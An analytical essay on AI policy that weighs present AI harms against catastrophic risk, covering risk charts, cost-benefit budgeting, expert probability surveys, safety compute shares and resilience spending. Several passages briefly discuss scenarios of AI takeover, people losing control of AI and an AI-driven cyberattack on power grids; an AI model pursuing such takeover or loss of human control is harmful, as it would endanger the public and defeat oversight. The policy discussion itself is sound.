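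The labels had also led people to misunderstand each other. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings with a survey in which experts didn't expect superhuman AI soon, but Bostrom's argument had never depended on its arriving soon. The scales clear up this kind of confusion, but better definitions won't settle whether to work on harms that are certain or harms that are extreme. They also won't settle other disagreements that Prunkl and Whittlestone list, about whether people alive today, or the worst off, have a special claim to help, and whether anyone can usefully prepare for systems that don't exist yet.

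Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, suggest working around the disagreements through an "incompletely theorized agreement", an idea from constitutional law. People who face an urgent practical problem but disagree on principles can agree on what to do without agreeing on why. Countries with very different philosophies accepted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in this way. Stix and Maas warn that policymakers may treat a divided field as a set of rival interest groups. They contrast nanotechnology researchers, who feuded publicly in the early 2000s, with the scientists whose united campaign against missile defences helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting them.

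Their candidates for agreement include military AI, disinformation and norms for publishing risky research. Near-miss reporting would be another good candidate, since vehicle regulators and frontier testing teams both need the data. They admit that such agreements can collapse when circumstances change, and can end debate too early. An agreement can also be too vague to commit anyone to anything. They point out that "Developers should ensure responsible AI" is useless, unlike a certification scheme with named tests. Their method works best for policies that both sides want, and doesn't help a regulator decide whether to hire another brake inspector or another pathogen specialist.

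Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, apply corporate risk management to the choice between addressing present and catastrophic AI risks. A chemical company has to prevent spills this year and also prepare for the failure of its whole business model, and its board would not consider either task a distraction from the other. The company charts each risk by likelihood and impact, and responds in proportion. It can reduce a risk, tolerate it, pass it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it. Sætra and Danaher tentatively rate AI bias as very likely but lower in impact, and extinction as unlikely but very high in impact.

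People have to state their assumptions to use the chart, so two officials can see whether they disagree about likelihood or about harm. But the answer depends on where they place each risk, and nobody knows where to place extinction. Sætra and Danaher also leave open whether regulatory attention is scarce. They expect some critics to refuse the exercise because choosing which risks to put on a chart is political. The linguist Emily Bender, for instance, has said that people worried about extinction are "not natural allies" of those working on present harms.

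### Small harms that add up to a catastrophe

The most ambitious argument is that present harms and catastrophe are not separate. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with an accumulative one, in which many smaller harms weaken society over the years until it collapses from a shock it would once have survived. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) had earlier argued that present AI harms could worsen other existential risks.

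Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a story set in 2040. Fake videos have destroyed trust in the news, AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, governments watch everyone, and household devices are easy to hack. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents, markets crash, and riots begin. People don't believe official announcements, governments can't cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars. None of the earlier problems could have ended civilisation, but each made it less able to recover.

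One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. That example shows how fast a crisis can spread, but most of the world recovered, so it doesn't show that a collapse would be permanent. Another objection is that nobody could predict such a complex set of causes. Kasirzadeh takes this as a reason to monitor the causes better.

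Loi and colleagues propose a similar chain, from human rights violations to democratic erosion, then to failures of coordination, and then to an inability to deal with existential threats. They call it about as plausible as a catastrophe from AI that pursues the wrong goals. But every step in the chain has to happen. If each of the three steps had a one-in-five chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence would have a 0.8% chance. This doesn't refute the idea, since there may be many such chains and stories of AI takeover also have several steps, but it suggests that accumulative risk is no easier to estimate than decisive risk.

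If Kasirzadeh is right, some ordinary regulation already reduces existential risk. A regulator that keeps faulty AI out of power stations makes an attack less likely to cause a blackout, whatever is behind the attack. Kasirzadeh wants a network of sector bodies that share data and watch for problems that reinforce one another, plus central oversight of the most advanced systems. This is a better argument for sector regulation than the claim that all AI harms are equally urgent. However, Kasirzadeh accepts that many social harms have no existential implications. Software that misreads mammograms can kill people, but it is hard to see how it would bring down a civilisation. To claim that its work reduces existential risk, a sector regulator would have to show that the harm it prevents would weaken something other systems depend on, such as electricity or banking. Central oversight would still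 need its own experts.

### Attention, committee time and staff

Public attention can grow. Suppose that AI's present harms have all the attention at first, and that a scare about extinction then multiplies total attention to AI by g and takes a share s of the new total. Present harms now get g × (1 − s) times as much attention as before, so they gain whenever

g > 1 / (1 − s)

If extinction takes 40% of the coverage, total coverage has to grow by about 67% for present harms to get as much as before. If total coverage doubles, present harms get 20% more. News coverage and web searches can easily double, which may be why studies of the public find so little distraction from present harms.

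Committee time is less flexible. If a parliamentary committee has ten days for AI and spends four on frontier models, six remain for present harms. The committee might find extra days by taking them from another subject, such as fisheries policy. But the same few officials spend months drafting each law, and they can't easily work on two at once.

The two concerns probably compete most for specialist staff, at least for a few years, because work on both requires the same scarce machine learning experts. But concern about catastrophe isn't the main reason sector regulators are short of people. The staff losses at America's vehicle safety agency, for example, had no evident connection to frontier AI.

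Hiring records could measure this competition for staff, although surveys can't. If most of the technical specialists at Britain's AI Security Institute came from AI companies, the institute has brought new expertise into government and taken little from the regulators. If many of them left a regulator to join, or turned down a job at one, concern about catastrophe would be drawing staff away from work on present harms, even though it mostly doesn't seem to distract the public from them.

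## How much to spend on each: the cost-benefit calculation

Even if alarm about catastrophe takes little attention from present harms, a government still has to decide how much to spend on each. Economists' rule for dividing a budget is to move money from one programme to the other until the last dollar spent on each does equal good.

Suppose that spending another $100 million on certification would prevent 40 deaths. The same sum spent on preventing a catastrophe that would kill a million people would also prevent 40 deaths on average if it cut the probability of the catastrophe by 40 in a million, or 0.004 percentage points. The money should go to preventing the catastrophe if it would cut the probability by more than that, and to certification if it would cut it by less.

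Returns usually fall as a programme grows, because officials take the cheapest measures first. These invented figures show the deaths that each successive $100 million would prevent:

| | First $100 million | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification | 40 | 25 | 10 |
| Preventing catastrophe | 60 | 30 | 10 |

A government with $300 million should fund the three options that prevent 60, 40 and 30 deaths. This puts $200 million into preventing catastrophe and $100 million into certification, and prevents 130 deaths in total. Spending everything on catastrophe would prevent 100, and spending everything on certification would prevent 75. The total size of a problem is therefore a poor guide to where the next dollar should go. Road accidents could kill more people than AI ever does, but the next dollar might still prevent more deaths if spent on AI catastrophe, if nobody had yet tried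 the cheap measures there.

### The value of a statistical life

The rule divides a budget but doesn't set its size. To set the size, governments use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount they will spend to prevent one expected death. They infer it from what people pay to reduce small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,180 to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay $11.8 million to prevent one expected death.

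That was the US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million. American agencies get such figures mostly from the extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs, while European ones tend to ask people directly. At $11.8 million per life, preventing 40 deaths is worth $472 million, so both programmes in the example are well worth their $100 million. The figure doesn't affect how the government should divide money between them, because it multiplies the benefits of both equally.

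### A $400 billion package against three catastrophes

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply this method to events that would kill at least five billion people. They take their probabilities mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the risk over a century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade. By these estimates, an American's chance of dying in one of these catastrophes in the next decade is about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

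They propose a package of measures that includes prototype vaccines, protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. With a world population of under nine billion, the benefit to the United States is:

- 0.1% × 5/9 × 330 million people ≈ 181,500 lives, after rounding down
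- 181,500 × $7 million ≈ $1.27 trillion
- $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion

The last line discounts the benefit by 7% a year, as if all of it arrived at the end of the decade. The package passes the cost-benefit test easily, even with the lowest official value of a life. About $517 billion of the benefit would go to Americans already alive, so the argument doesn't depend on future generations. Shulman and Thornley think this is an advantage because longtermist arguments would justify imposing extreme costs on people today, which voters wouldn't accept.

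With inputs they consider more realistic, the benefit is over 20 times the cost. Most of the increase comes from assuming that risk falls by 0.5 percentage points instead of 0.1, which multiplies the benefit by five. Valuing each life at $11.8 million multiplies it by 1.7, and using a discount rate of 3% multiplies it by about 1.5.

AI safety and governance account for only about $10 billion of the package, or 3% of the costs they itemise. Most of the rest is for pandemics, so the result for the whole package is weak evidence about spending on AI. On their cautious assumptions, the $10 billion for AI would pay for itself if it cut the risk by about 0.0015 percentage points, or one chance in 65,000. Ord's 10% is a personal judgement, but if it is right, the spending would need to remove only about a 700th of the decade's AI risk, which seems modest.

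The pandemic measures have better support. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures cost. Pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century, so Shulman and Thornley can justify these measures from history, without forecasting anything unprecedented, and nobody can yet do the same for AI.

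### Jones on the share of national income

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, considers AI alone. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist, starts from the pandemic too. Americans gave up about 4% of a year's gross domestic product (GDP), the country's total output, in response to a disease that threatened to kill about 0.3% of them. Many experts think AI is at least as dangerous as that. A short formula gives the share of income, s, that people should spend on reducing the risk:

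s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here δ is the risk and η is the percentage by which it falls when spending rises by 1%. V is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption, about 180 for a life worth $10 million. With a risk of 1% and an η of 0.01, the right-hand side is 1.8%.

The full model replaces the fixed η with a curve. If people spend x, the remaining risk is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

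where δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the part that money can remove, and α measures how effective the money is. Jones assumes an initial risk of 1% that arrives after ten years. Half of it is removable, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that half. The best policy in the model is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

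| Assumption | Baseline | Spending with a lower value | Spending with a higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial risk | 1% | 8.3% of GDP (risk of 0.5%) | 23.2% (2%) |
| Part of the risk that is removable | 50% | 5.9% (20%) | 20.8% (80%) |
| Part of that removed by a year's GDP | 50% | 7.2% (20%) | 12.5% (80%) |
| Value of a statistical life | $10 million | 8.3% ($5 million) | 20.2% ($15 million) |
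| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 16.9% (5) | 10.2% (20) |
| Future generations counted | None | Not applicable | 29.5% (one) |

Jones's estimate of the best amount to spend rises most when it counts one future generation, and falls most when it assumes that less of the risk can be removed. Jones also ran ten million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in 33.1% of the runs, because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it. In the version published as a book chapter, Jones kept the claim that most scenarios justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year.

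These percentages look much too high, even on the paper's own figures. Jones values removing all the removable risk at about 0.6 years of GDP. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs almost 1.6 years of GDP and removes only two thirds of that risk, so the cost is about four times the benefit. The equations seem to measure the value of life in years of consumption but the cost in ten-year periods, which makes the cost look ten times too small.

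When both are measured in years, the first dollar returns about 40 cents under the baseline assumptions, and the best amount to spend is nothing. The short formula, corrected in the same way, gives about 0.18% of GDP a year, or some $50 billion for the United States. The answers are so far apart because the formula's fixed η makes the first dollars extremely effective, while the curve makes even trillions of dollars only moderately useful. Nobody has measured which is closer to the truth. The answer therefore depends more on what the first few billion dollars can achieve than on the value of a life, and their effect is the part of the calculation with the least evidence.

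### Requiring developers to spend more on safety

A government can also increase safety work without paying for it, by requiring developers to do more. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that initially spends 50% of its computing power on making models more capable, 5% on making them safer and 45% on serving customers. The model covers 18 months in which AI progresses from automating coding to outperforming top experts, and it assumes a 75% chance that people lose control of AI during that time.

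Raising safety's share of computing power to about 15%, which reduces service to customers, lowers that chance to 58%. Devoting more than a third to safety at the start and less later lowers it to 51% with the same loss of service, because early discoveries protect everything that follows. If the initial risk is 25%, this schedule lowers it to 14%.

Gan takes the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the productivity of safety research so that a year's pause would lower the risk to 40%. These figures are therefore not forecasts. The model also assumes that safety research works, so its results can't be evidence for that. It is more useful for deciding whether to take computing power from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers costs less in the baseline, but taking it from capability research costs less when that research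 uses more than 64% of the total. One developer's accounts for the first half of 2026 suggest a share of at least 73%, although that figure includes computing power used for free users and some safety work.

Gan also cites a 2024 paper in which Yoshua Bengio and others called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. In Gan's starting allocation, a third of research computing would be about 18% of all computing, more than three times the current safety share. "Ethical use" covers work on bias as well as on catastrophe, so the proposal leaves the split between them open. Nobody derived the one-third figure from what extra spending would achieve. A developer could also meet it by relabelling ordinary research, since the same work often makes a model both safer and more capable. Still, a rough minimum may be better than waiting for a precise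 one, and the companies that create the risk would pay most of the cost.

### Where the probabilities come from

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey led partly from MIT, provides the most detailed recent estimates. In late 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 kinds of AI risk. They saw one another's anonymous reasons and could revise their answers over three rounds. For each risk in their own field, they divided 100 percentage points between five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

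The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if governments and companies did nothing new. The average estimate was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities in AI systems and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. These numbers are far higher than the ones in the cost-benefit papers, but they measure something different, because an outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to something like democracy. At $10 million per life, a million deaths are equivalent to $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. An expert who gave a 20% chance may have been thinking mostly of expensive cyberattacks, so a regulator can't use that figure as the probability of a million deaths.

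The panel may also have been unusually worried, because some experts volunteered and each rated only familiar risks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme events than people with good forecasting records do. When Slattery (2026) announced the results online in *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a commenter, Vasco Grilo, asked whether the answers would change much if the questions covered every cause instead of just AI. If not, the experts may have been describing existing dangers that now happen to involve AI. A government should pay AI regulators only to reduce the risk that AI adds.

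The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* used a clearer threshold, the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. In May and June 2026, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe on that scale by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progresses slowly and 1% if it progresses rapidly. Ten percent of the world is about 800 million people, so these estimates imply at least 640,000 expected deaths in the slow scenario and at least 8 million in the rapid one. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, which looks increasingly unlikely now that agents do a growing share of research at the leading laboratories. Even 640,000 expected deaths would justify spending a lot on prevention, provided that the spending reduced the risk.

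### Whether spending lowers the risk

Saeri and colleagues also asked about a world in which governments and companies made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce AI risks. The estimated chance of catastrophe fell by nine or ten points, to 12% each for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks. That is about a hundred times the reduction Shulman and Thornley needed to justify their whole package. But Saeri and colleagues didn't specify what the efforts were or what they cost, and their question assumed the efforts were cost-effective, which is what a cost-benefit calculation has to establish.

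Shulman and Thornley base their estimate on a thought experiment in which readers imagine thousands of worlds that fit what we know about ours. They judge that the package would prevent a global catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of these worlds. The estimate is plausible for vaccines and wastewater monitoring, which work in known ways, but harder to assess for research on controlling AI systems that don't exist yet.

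A regulator can at least include the chance of failure. A programme with a one-in-ten chance of working must cut the risk by 0.04 points when it works, rather than 0.004, to match the certification example. Some programmes could raise the risk. For example, OpenAI's safety tests led to the Hugging Face break-in, and safety research can help make models more capable. The evidence for certification also has gaps, notably on whether AI medical devices help patients. A regulator could close those gaps with ordinary trials, but could not use trials to count the catastrophes a programme prevented.

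The calculation becomes unreliable when it multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous loss. If an event would kill eight billion people, a $100 million programme would need to cut its probability by only one in 200 million to match the 40 lives saved by certification. No evidence could distinguish such a small cut from no effect or a small increase, so anyone could justify almost any programme by imagining more victims. Shulman and Thornley mostly avoid this problem, because neither a 1% risk of dying in ten years nor a cut of one in 1,000 is tiny. For smaller probabilities, a sensible rule would be to fund a programme only if its supporters can explain how it reduces the risk and name a result that would show it wasn't working.

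### Discounting and irreversibility

Discounting matters less if the danger is close. At 7% a year, a life saved in ten years counts for about half as much as one saved now, and at 3% for about three quarters. Over 50 years, its value falls to about 3% of the original at the higher rate and 23% at the lower. People who expect dangerous AI within a decade can therefore accept the government's usual rates and still favour large spending. For someone who expects it in 2076, the choice of rate could determine whether large spending is justified.

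Regulators have reason to spend somewhat more on preventing irreversible losses than the expected number of deaths alone would justify. A government that spends too little on testing brakes can count the extra deaths and correct its budget the next year, but nobody would be left to correct a mistake that caused human extinction. Avoiding an irreversible mistake also preserves the chance to act on better information later.

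The argument for giving irreversible harms extra weight applies to only part of what laws call catastrophic risk. An attack that killed 60 people would meet California's threshold for catastrophe, but it would be no more irreversible than 60 deaths on the road. Societies can recover even from disasters that kill millions, as they did after COVID-19 killed more than seven million people. The argument does apply to extinction, permanent collapse and steps that nobody can undo, such as publishing the weights of a dangerous model.

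Laws can be hard to reverse too. A badly designed licensing system could last for decades and keep useful products from people who need them, whereas the government can close a wasteful testing team and limit the loss. Irreversibility is therefore a stronger argument for spending on research and testing than for strict permanent rules.

### Institutions before the harm

Building a competent regulator can take many years, because a government has to pass a law, hire specialists and develop tests, as the unfinished standards for aircraft and cars show. If a government waits for proof of the danger before it starts, the harm could occur before the regulator is ready to prevent it.

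Suppose that a testing body takes four years to build, costs $100 million a year, and would halve a 0.1% yearly chance of an event that kills a million people. Waiting three years for better evidence means three more years without protection, which costs 1,500 expected deaths if the danger is real. Starting now costs $300 million more, which could have prevented 120 deaths through certification. If p is the chance that the danger is real, starting now is better when

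1,500 × p > 120

or when p is above 8%. A government can be fairly sceptical about AI catastrophe and still have good reason to start.

Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* uses the same reasoning against Amodei's view that transparency laws are the right place to start on the risk of losing control of AI. Disclosure is meant to give legislators evidence for stricter rules later. But Amodei also expected very powerful AI within one or two years, and legislators rarely pass even one major law that quickly. His worry about "safety theater", rules that look protective but do little, is still reasonable, because a body set up too early may develop tests for the wrong danger. But such a body can change its tests much faster than a legislature can change a law, so the lead-time argument is strongest for hiring and training people.

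Governments without such bodies can still act quickly, but crudely. On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most capable models. The company switched both models off for every customer within hours, according to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*. An agency with its own test results might have found a narrower restriction.

Sector regulators also need time to prepare. Driverless fleets are growing before any federal test of their driving exists, so the road agency has reason to hire software engineers now. Unlike in a catastrophe, though, deaths from a delay in hiring would accumulate gradually, and regulators could see it happening.

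### What governments spend now

America's road safety agency has about $1.58 billion for 2026 and had 554 employees in January. By comparison, the safety unit of the EU's AI Office has just over 40 staff, and Britain's AI Security Institute was receiving about £66 million a year in 2025. Totals for the American medical device and aviation regulators would be misleading, because the FDA also inspects food and the FAA runs air traffic control. Even the road agency spends most of its budget on work unrelated to AI, including safety grants to the states.

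The closest American equivalent to the British institute is CAISI, the federal body that would test frontier models under OpenAI's plan. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described CAISI as "tiny", without a permanent leader and no longer publishing its research. Its staff were reporting to the White House, which raised doubts about its independence. Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026) reported that its director had resigned in July after three months and that the head of its parent agency had taken over temporarily.

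Congress could make CAISI's position more secure. In June the House science committee approved a bill to establish it in law and authorise funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $81 billion in regular spending for a group of departments and agencies that includes CAISI's parent. Just 0.1% of that would be about $81 million, roughly what Britain's institute was getting.

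The small size of the teams working on frontier models doesn't prove that governments neglect catastrophe, since the rule concerns the next dollar, not the total. But such teams would need to prevent very few deaths to justify their cost. At $11.8 million per life, the road agency justifies its whole budget if it prevents 134 deaths a year, about 0.3% of the roughly 41,000 on American roads. A team of 40 specialists who cost $200,000 each would need to prevent less than one expected death a year, which it could do by cutting the annual chance of a million-death event by about one in 1.5 million.

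Both seem worth funding, and neither is expensive by the standards of a national budget, so a government can pay for a competent frontier testing team without taking money from road safety. The shortage of machine-learning specialists is a harder limit than money, and Congress couldn't end it quickly even if it gave both agencies all the money they asked for.

### Resilience as a third option

A government can also try to limit the damage when prevention fails. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue for a broad set of defences, of which making AI systems behave as intended is only one. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, "the most neglected component today" and want it to become central. They think AI will transform society, but that how fast depends more on people and organisations than on what models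 can do. Two of them took a similar view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, which compared AI to electricity and the internet.

Spending on resilience can serve both aims. If a hospital keeps backups that an intruder can't reach and its staff can work on paper for a week, patients are safer during a software failure or an attack by AI agents or ordinary criminals. Suppose that $100 million spent this way prevents 25 deaths in everyday incidents and also cuts the chance of a million-death catastrophe by 0.002 percentage points, which prevents another 20 deaths in expectation. This spending does less for everyday safety than certification and less against catastrophe than a specialised programme might, but its total of 45 is more than the 40 in the original example.

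The experts and experienced forecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute thought AI would more likely than not cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050. The causes they named most often were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Hardening power grids and hospitals addresses both, and would be useful even if AI progress stalled, since Americans reported almost $21 billion in cybercrime losses in 2025.

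The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues would probably start with information, finance and national security, which they rated as the sectors most vulnerable to AI. Health care scored high on some risks, such as loss of privacy and overreliance on AI. A government that chose hospitals, power grids and transport because their failures are easy to picture might leave banks exposed.

Resilience is probably not the most neglected defence, at least in funding. The United States spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019, while Shulman and Thornley put spending on preventing AI catastrophe at less than $100 million a year worldwide. Britain's recent funding for biological and cyber defence also exceeded the new money for its AI institute. Resilience may still be neglected relative to need, because it has so much to cover. Every hospital needs its own backups and training, whereas improving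 one laboratory's safeguards can protect everyone its model might harm. A national wastewater monitoring system alone would cost an estimated $18.4 billion to set up and $10.4 billion a year to run.

Resilience also can't replace the other two. Backup generators don't help a pedestrian whom a driverless car fails to detect, and a hospital that can work on paper may still be overwhelmed by an engineered pandemic. Resilience measures are most valuable when they are cheap, work whatever the cause, and protect something many other services depend on. Reliable electricity for hospitals and water plants meets all three conditions, and a government could pay for it without first deciding how likely an AI catastrophe is.
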